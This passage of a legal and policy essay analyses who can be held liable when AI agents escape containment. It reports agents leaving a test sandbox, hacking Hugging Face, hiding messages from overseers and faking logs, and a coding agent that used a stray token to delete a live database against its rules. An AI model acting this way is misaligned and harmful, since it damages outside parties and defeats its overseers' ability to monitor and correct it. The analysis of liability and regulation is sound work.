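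The evidence of a breach of duty is fairly good. OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet, and it has accepted that the guardrails in its products would have caught the activity. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, called the episode a containment failure with the safeties turned off.

OpenAI would have two main answers. The first is that its agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which the company could not have fixed without knowing about it. But OpenAI was testing how well the models could find flaws, so it should have expected them to look for flaws in their own environment. OpenAI also says that the suits against it single out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A court would treat that as relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs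 lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway because a whole industry can be slow to take an obvious precaution.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, as saying that courts "need not always pierce the black box to assign liability", meaning that they do not always have to examine a model's inner workings. She compares an AI case to one about a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault from the event itself. Fault is harder to infer when a model escapes, because even a careful developer might fail to contain a sufficiently capable model, whereas a careful driver does not run red lights.

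OpenAI could argue, though weakly, that the agents' decision to attack Hugging Face broke the chain of causation between the company's carelessness and the harm. A harmful act by somebody or something else does not break the chain when the danger of that act is what made the conduct careless. Hugging Face's own security may matter more, because the agents got in partly through weaknesses in it. California juries divide fault by percentage, so they might reduce the award.

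Hugging Face's loss is probably modest. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications were affected. If 15 engineers spent three weeks on the investigation at $100 an hour, their time would cost $180,000. If a jury then put 20% of the fault on Hugging Face, it would receive $144,000, less than the legal fees for a contested trial. Hugging Face also has business reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which has brought it into a programme that gives trusted organisations access to OpenAI's models. A non-profit law group, not Hugging Face, brought the first suit over the break-in.

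So Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence and might well win, but the award would probably be tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. The same suit would fail against a developer that had sealed its test environment properly, watched the agents and stopped the test at the first alarm. Hugging Face would then bear the cost of an attack by somebody else's software, and nobody would be legally at fault.

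### Trespass to computers

The tort of trespass to chattels covers interference with someone else's movable property, and American courts have applied it to computers since the 1990s. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California used it to stop an auction-comparison company whose program was sending eBay around 100,000 requests a day. The court readily treated the company as the trespasser, even though an automated program did the interfering.

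Trespass is an intentional tort, but it requires little intent. A person who drives off in someone else's car, honestly thinking it is their own, meets the requirement because they intended to drive it. But nobody at OpenAI sent the agents to Hugging Face, whereas Bidder's Edge sent its program to eBay, so a trespass claim faces much the same difficulty as a claim under the CFAA.

A trespass claim also requires harm to the computers themselves or to their owner's use of them. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent six critical emails to as many as 35,000 of its staff. Intel complained about the time employees spent reading and blocking them. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their working. The time engineers spend investigating an intrusion is arguably the same kind of loss. Hugging Face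 would have a stronger claim if it had to take servers offline and rebuild them, because the trespass would then have deprived it of their use.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even if they took every precaution. The rule covers uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. If courts applied it to the testing of advanced AI models, a victim would not need to prove a breach, which would close the gap that Weil describes. Weil favours this approach, and Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*.

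To apply strict liability, a court would have to go well beyond the decided cases, because the rule protects people and property against physical harm, and stolen code is not obviously physical harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak. Evidence that OpenAI could easily have contained its agents would therefore support a negligence claim by Hugging Face but weaken a strict liability claim. Strict liability fits best if even careful developers cannot reliably contain their agents. That may be true of the most capable models, but a developer is unlikely to admit it.

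### Product liability for a model that nobody has sold

A manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries caused by a defective product. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit the user's head, and the California Supreme Court held the manufacturer liable for placing a defective article on the market. Both buyers and bystanders can sue.

Claimants are now using product liability law against chatbot companies. One woman sued X.AI after its chatbot altered photographs of her at other users' request. She sued only the company, not the users, and her claims include defective design and failure to warn, according to Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies*. Tech Observer describes a California proceeding that combines many product claims over ChatGPT. Defendants commonly argue that a chatbot is a service, not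 a product.

In the test escape, a strict product liability claim fails at an earlier step, because the rule applies only to those who sell or otherwise distribute a product, and a developer that tests a model on its own computers has done neither. One of the two OpenAI models in the July break-in was a research model that the company never intended to release. The rationale for strict liability also fits poorly. Courts impose it partly because sellers profit from products that their customers cannot inspect, and Hugging Face was not a customer for the model. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, which covers a company's experiments as well as its products. But the most capable models spend their riskiest period inside the company, where strict liability, the rule more favorable to claimants, does not apply.

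### PocketOS and the contract

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, is a real example of careless deployment, where a company gives an agent a lawful job and supervises it badly. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what happened there in late April 2026, when the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database. The deletion also erased the backups, which were stored close by. It took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent's written account afterwards listed the ones it had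 broken.

PocketOS was both the operator and the first victim, so its rights against the other companies depend mostly on contracts. Four companies contributed to the loss. PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could find it, the maker of Cursor built the tool, Anthropic trained the model, and the cloud provider let a single command destroy the data without a second check. Software contracts between businesses usually exclude lost profits and cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees paid over the previous year. A customer that pays $200 a month under such a contract can recover at most $2,400, even if the deletion costs it $500,000. American courts generally enforce these terms between companies, although many make an exception for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. The rule against recovering purely financial losses in tort also tends to limit the customer to claims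 under its contract.

Car rental businesses that lost their bookings would seek compensation from PocketOS, and blaming the agent would not help the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, and awarded the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars. The customers who receive forged court summonses in the careless deployment could sue the small company on similar reasoning if the forgery had cost them money.

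The practical remedy for future customers is a better contract. Zick advises companies that buy AI systems to sign contracts that require containment, human approval for privileged actions, a way to shut the system off, and vendor coverage of specified losses. This is sound advice for a buyer with bargaining power, but it does not help a third party such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI about the test.

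### The European directives

European product liability law has moved further than American law. Directive 2024/2853, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a disk or over the internet. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove fault. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release.

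Some of the directive's rules make it easier to prove a claim about a complex system. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers cannot exclude these rules by contract.

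Only natural persons can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property and data that people use only for professional purposes are not covered, which excludes both Hugging Face and PocketOS. A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A claimant injured by the test escape might argue that a developer puts a model into service when it first uses the model commercially for itself, but a test is a weak example of commercial use. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt.

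A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped businesses bring claims that depend on fault. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. If a defendant had broken a duty of care, courts would in certain cases have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company in Hugging Face's position therefore has to rely on its own country's law of negligence. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs defective products, and lawyers disagree about whether software on its own counts as a product.

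### The Federal Trade Commission

Regulators can bring civil cases without a claimant who has already lost something. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC act against unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or "is likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC can therefore, in principle, act before anyone is hurt.

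The FTC has also used this power when someone else did the harmful act. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), hackers had broken into a hotel group's computers three times and taken the payment card details of more than 600,000 customers. The Third Circuit allowed the FTC to sue the hotel group over its poor security. By the same reasoning, it seems a company could also be answerable for failing to contain its own software.

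Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, rejects the idea that an AI system's autonomy changes who is responsible for the harm it causes. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports that at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He dismissed the idea that agents have "wills and desires of their own" and added, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

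This is a good answer to a company that blames its model, but the hammer is a poor comparison for the test escape, because nobody aimed the agents at Hugging Face. Ferguson responded that companies say agents broke loose, but the audit trails show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". The published accounts of the July break-in support this only loosely. OpenAI instructed its agents to attack the targets in the test, but nobody instructed them to attack an outside company. The PocketOS agent violated its written instructions. Ferguson would have a stronger argument if he said, as the FTC did against the hotel group, that the company's own precautions were unreasonable, because that theory doesn't require an instruction.

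The FTC has begun to investigate. A senior official said on 30 September that it would demand information and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, according to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Several things limit what may follow:

- *Injury to consumers.* The victims in July were mainly a company and the owners of data it held. The FTC often counts small businesses as consumers, but it would have to show substantial injury or the likelihood of it.
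- *Ferguson's own record.* In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, notes that Ferguson insisted on proof of substantial, unavoidable injury. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025.
- *Money.* Since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC cannot use its main route to court to recover money for consumers, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice.
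- *Willingness.* Ferguson told a Senate committee in April 2026 that the FTC should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator", as Hughes (2026) reported in *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*.

A deception case would be easier to bring than an unfairness case, because it concerns what people at the company told the public. If a developer promised that it tested its models under constant supervision and did not, people made the false statement, so a court would not need to decide whose act the hacking was. A developer can avoid this kind of liability, though, by promising less.

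### State attorneys general

California has used both theories. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

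One claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law. Private claimants under that law must have lost money or property, but the attorney general need not show that anyone has. The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be at most $400,000. If it counted every user reached by a misleading statement, the total could be far higher, so the dispute over counting may matter more than the one over fault. Attorney General Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

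The other claim is public nuisance, an old tort that covers interference with rights the whole community shares, such as blocking a road or fouling a river. It comes closest to answering step 4, because a court can order the defendant to remove a danger that has not yet injured anyone. But courts disagree about how broadly the tort applies. California's courts have used it to make paint companies help pay for removing old lead paint from homes. Oklahoma's Supreme Court in 2021 overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it did not want nuisance to become a general remedy for harmful products. OpenAI would argue that a series of past tests, since tightened, is not a continuing nuisance. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California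 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, so it will test whether these legal theories work against a released AI product. More than a dozen attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in. But other states might not follow California, and a state can choose not to sue a company it wants to attract.

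### Harm without a claimant

Private claimants can sue in federal court only if they have standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications. They feared that it would pick up their own calls, and some had flown abroad to speak to sources in person. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue because the interception they feared was not "certainly impending", and that they could not create an injury by spending money to guard against an interception that might never happen.

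California argues in its complaint that businesses should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Under *Clapper*, a business that buys extra security because it fears another escape would probably have no claim of its own in federal court.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is stricter in one respect, because it denied damages to people whose records a company had unlawfully mishandled. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent the marked reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could claim damages. The other people's false labels had stayed in TransUnion's files, and the risk that somebody might see them later did not entitle those people to damages.

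Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations about intrusions by its agents, in addition to the July break-in. Some of those agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. If an agent copied an employee's record but nobody ever read it, the employee is in a similar position to the 6,332 people who lost. Lower courts disagree about whether people can sue over stolen data, and an employee has a much better case if the data appeared in public. State courts set their own rules on standing, but a negligence claim there still needs an actual loss. If a model escapes from a test and the developer catches it before it reaches anyone else's computer, nobody has been injured, so nobody can sue.

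Other victims lose too little for a claim to be worthwhile. Suppose the ownerless system, running where nobody controls it, takes $3 from each of two million bank accounts, or $6 million in total. No account holder will hire a lawyer over $3, and many will not notice the loss. A class action lets one claimant sue on behalf of everyone in this situation, but it requires a defendant. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion, which suggests that some victims will never learn that they have a claim.

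A victim may also know about the harm but not whose model caused it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a drug decades earlier could not tell which company had made the pills, and the California Supreme Court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. Those manufacturers had all made the same drug, whereas AI models differ in how well their developers contain them, so a court would have less reason to spread the loss among developers.

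When an AI system has no owner, there may be no one to pay damages. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard compare AI systems to the animals of medieval English law. Systems with an accountable owner are dogs, some of them dangerous, and dangerous systems that nobody answers for are wolves. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, treats the July break-in as a version of the wolf, but it is a poor example because OpenAI trained the models, ran them and can pay for the damage. A model that had copied itself onto hijacked computers would be a better example, although its developer could still face a negligence claim if it had carelessly let the model escape.

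Even a rich defendant can owe more than it has. The utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 because it expected about $30 billion in wildfire claims. A developer worth $500 billion would lose no more from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $500 billion one, so liability gives it no reason to guard against the additional harm. Nobody could sue over a loss of control that killed most of humanity, because there would be no court to hear the claim.

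### Weil's proposal

Weil proposes using the smaller cases that do reach court to make developers pay in advance for the worst risks. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines the framework, which consists of strict liability, compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that no insurer could cover. Courts normally reserve punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation, for malice or something close to it, but Weil would allow them even when no human acted maliciously or recklessly.

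Suppose that a developer is planning a test with weak containment, and that the following figures are correct:

- There is a 1 in 50 chance that a model will escape and do $2 million of damage to another company.
- There is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that it will instead cause a disaster costing $10 trillion, far more than the developer could pay.
- Better containment would cost $3 million and prevent both.

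If the developer only has to compensate victims, the escape costs it $40,000 on average ($2 million divided by 50). A disaster would add little to that, because the developer can never pay more than it owns. If it is worth $500 billion, the addition is $500,000 on average. The developer therefore saves money by leaving the containment weak. But the disaster costs society $10 million on average, so spending $3 million on stronger containment is worthwhile.

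Under Weil's approach, a court that heard the smaller case would add punitive damages of $500 million, which is the average cost of the disaster ($10 million) divided by the chance of the smaller escape (1/50). The developer would then face an average of $10 million in punitive damages, so it would buy the containment.

The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure:

| Chance of the disaster | Average cost of the disaster | Punitive damages after a small escape |
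|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $100,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $50 billion |

Experts on AI disagree about the risk by much more than the range in this table, and a jury would have to choose a figure. Weil could answer that ignoring the risk amounts to setting the figure at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. That is a fair reply, but it supports having some extra penalty more than it supports any particular amount.

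The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. The award in the example is 250 times the compensation. At a ratio of nine, the court could add only $18 million, which would cost the developer $360,000 on average, and the weak containment would again be the cheaper choice. Weil's best precedent is *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and the plaintiff was the potential victim of the greater harm. The Court has since held, in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case.

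Another objection is economic. Developers do not capture all the benefits of AI, so making them pay for all of its risks might stop some useful work. Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to settle quietly with victims, or to hide incidents that victims had not noticed.

For step 4, the most important objection to Weil's method is that somebody must still suffer a modest, provable loss first. The 2026 break-ins suggest that dangerous models may tend to cause small harms before large ones, in which case the method works. It fails, though, if a model behaves well until it can do something irreversible, or if every early escape ends without damage. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, since an insurer has to set a premium before anything goes wrong and can refuse to cover a badly contained test. But insurers cannot price the largest risks, which is why Weil wants punitive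 damages for them.

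## Laws in force that name loss of control

A regulator can enforce a preventive duty without an injured claimant or proof of a guilty mind. California, New York and the European Union have imposed such duties on developers of the most advanced AI models, and their laws cover models that act on their own as well as people who misuse them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of these laws. California officials concluded that their state's law did not require OpenAI to report it.

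### What California's SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California was the first state with a statute specifically for frontier AI, the most advanced models. The Act applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

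Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The Act's text, which a database of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

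- *Weapons help.* It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- *Unsupervised conduct.* It acts with no meaningful human oversight, and what it does is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- *Evading control.* It evades the control of its developer or user.

Helping someone get a weapon is usually misuse, because somebody has to want the weapon. The other two dangers can arise without anyone ordering or intending what the model does, or even knowing about it. But the clause on acts that would be crimes if a human committed them only describes a danger that developers must plan for. It makes nobody guilty when a model steals. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, says that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems.

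The clause does not apply to cyberattacks, so a model's attack counts even if a human who did the same thing would have a defence. This would help the Act cover Anthropic's break-ins, where the talk of a simulation might have excused a human. An attack on a real company is arguably still a cyberattack, though the Act does not define the word.

The Act does not define "loss of control" either. The phrase appears in the legislature's opening findings, next to hacking and biological attacks, and again in the list of incidents that developers must report. A California court would probably consult the legislature's own papers, such as *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September. It uses the phrase for models that cause harm while no human is directly in control of them, and the July break-in easily fits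 that description. OpenAI could argue for a stricter meaning, under which a developer loses control only if it tries to stop a model and fails. It could then say that it never lost control of the agents, because it would have switched them off if it had noticed them.

### Duties that depend on a company's own promises

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in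 good faith.

The Act does not specify how safe a model has to be, but it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt or meant any harm. This could apply to the test escape, in which a model under test attacks an outsider without being told to. If a developer committed in its framework to constant monitoring of its tests and nobody was watching, the developer would have broken the law whether or not the model got out.

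California Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI similarly alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", although the complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The framework duty also does little to constrain a company that promises little in its framework. And a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company to which it applies.

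A narrower flaw is that the Act's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, though all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law but face no penalty under it.

### The incidents that developers must report

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The definitions were considerably broader in July 2025, according to an earlier bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

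| Incident | July 2025 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or copies them out | No harm needed | Must result in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
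| Loss of control of a model | Must cause death, injury or damage to money or property | Must cause death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | No further condition | Must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The committee's September analysis says legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, including by limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The same round of amendments removed independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

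Oddly, a developer must report losing control of a model that breaks one person's wrist, but not one that wipes out $900 million of business records and hurts nobody, unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The problem is more serious for ownerless systems, which run where nobody controls them. A model that copied its own weights onto hijacked computers could be on its way to becoming one. Under the July draft, the developer would probably have had to report the copying alone, but under the final Act somebody generally has to be hurt first.

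### The break-in and SB 53

In the week after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reviewed the four kinds of incident and concluded that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report. Three of the four require actual harm of a kind that did not occur, since nobody was injured and Hugging Face's losses were far below $1 billion. The fourth kind is deception, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met all of its conditions.

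They were unsure in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence is now better. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI either, since the company designed its test to bring out hacking skills, not attempts to deceive its own staff.

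The remaining condition is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because an incident with no injuries and little financial loss falls far short of mass casualties. One could reply that about 700 agents cooperating for days to break into a company that nobody had told them to attack is good evidence that a far worse attack is more likely than people had thought. I expect a court would take that reply seriously, but the developer's own lawyers decide first whether the condition is met, and they have strong reasons to read it strictly.

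The state agreed with the strict reading. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Outside researchers did not publish their findings about the agents' behaviour until late August. In September, Mission Local quoted a spokesperson for the office as saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but in this case a developer's own models attacked another company, which is much rarer than an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

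OpenAI could have filed a report voluntarily, but outsiders cannot easily find out whether it did, because the Act exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The office must produce its first anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed on 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. The office must review developers' reports but can ignore those from the public.

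A report would also have told the state very little. The form has to cover only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list questions this would leave unanswered, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and whether anyone had seen similar incidents before. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state's November complaint says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

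Arnold and Llerena also argue that the law is circular. A reporting law is meant to prompt a full investigation, but a developer often needs that investigation to know whether a model was deceptive or whether catastrophe has become more likely. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. A regulator with rulemaking powers would fill in the details. Under that standard, OpenAI would clearly have had to report.

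### SB 1047

SB 53's if-committed-by-a-human clause comes from SB 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version that covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, caused by a model acting autonomously. The model's conduct had to be something that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it "with the requisite mental state". SB 53 omits the words about mental state. That matters little in a law about planning and reporting, but it would matter a lot in one that imposed liability.

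SB 1047 also treated incidents differently. Its June version would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any event that demonstrably increased the risk of such a disaster, even if nobody was hurt. A model autonomously doing something no user requested could qualify, as could a critical failure of a developer's controls.

Wiener, who was running for Congress, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in was probably the kind of event the bill described, but the developer would still have had to accept that it made a disaster more likely. That condition is close to the one Arnold and Llerena find hardest in SB 53.

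The 72-hour deadline would not have made the break-in public any sooner, because OpenAI told the public one day after connecting its agents with the attack. A law requiring OpenAI to report the forbidden internet access that its staff saw in late May might have mattered much more, because even a 15-day deadline would have expired a month before the break-in began.

The law firm ZwillGen lists other parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out, including safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. An outside auditor might have noticed that nobody was watching the tests closely enough. The shutdown requirement would have helped less in July, because OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents but did not know it needed to.

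### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to amend it. The bill they had first passed was closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this was evidence of increased risk. The amended Act drops the ban and borrows most of SB 53's language. Arnold and Llerena say that New York, California and Illinois (in SB 315) now define a critical safety incident identically, so California's injury requirement, which excluded the July break-in, also applies in the other two states.

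The remaining differences mostly concern enforcement. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and can make rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. Before Hochul signed the bill, San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* judged that New York's legislators had largely preserved stiff fines, but the governor's amendments then removed most of the difference between the two states' fines.

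The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply in July 2026. If the same break-in happened in 2027, the shorter deadline would matter only if the event counted as an incident. The office's rulemaking power is more promising, because the office could require developers to give more detail. The office probably could not remove the requirement of death or injury, since a regulator usually cannot rewrite a definition that the legislature has enacted.

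### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is one if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and mitigate the risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025. The duty to mitigate goes further than anything in SB 53, because a developer can violate it even if it publishes everything and keeps all its promises.

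Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The loss of data at Hugging Face might count as serious harm to property, although the modest cost makes this doubtful. The better argument is that if the agents copied Europeans' personal data, somebody may have breached data protection law, which exists partly to protect fundamental rights.

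The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The four risks its signatories must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Unlike SB 53, it defines loss of control, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The word "reliably" is useful because a developer that could have stopped its agents only if an outsider had first told it about them did not have reliable control.

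Signatories also agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and to proceed with a model only if its risk stays within that limit. They must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning of the model's involvement. OpenAI, which signed the Code, linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July if the Code applied. Any such report would be confidential.

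It is uncertain whether the Code applied, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This would probably exempt the research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It would not exempt GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. This weakens any argument that the test fell under the Act once the agents reached another company's servers. The most dangerous stage of a model's life may therefore be the least regulated in Europe, much as it is under the rules on product liability.

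The EU's penalties are much larger than the American ones. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in ended.

### Disclosure as a first step

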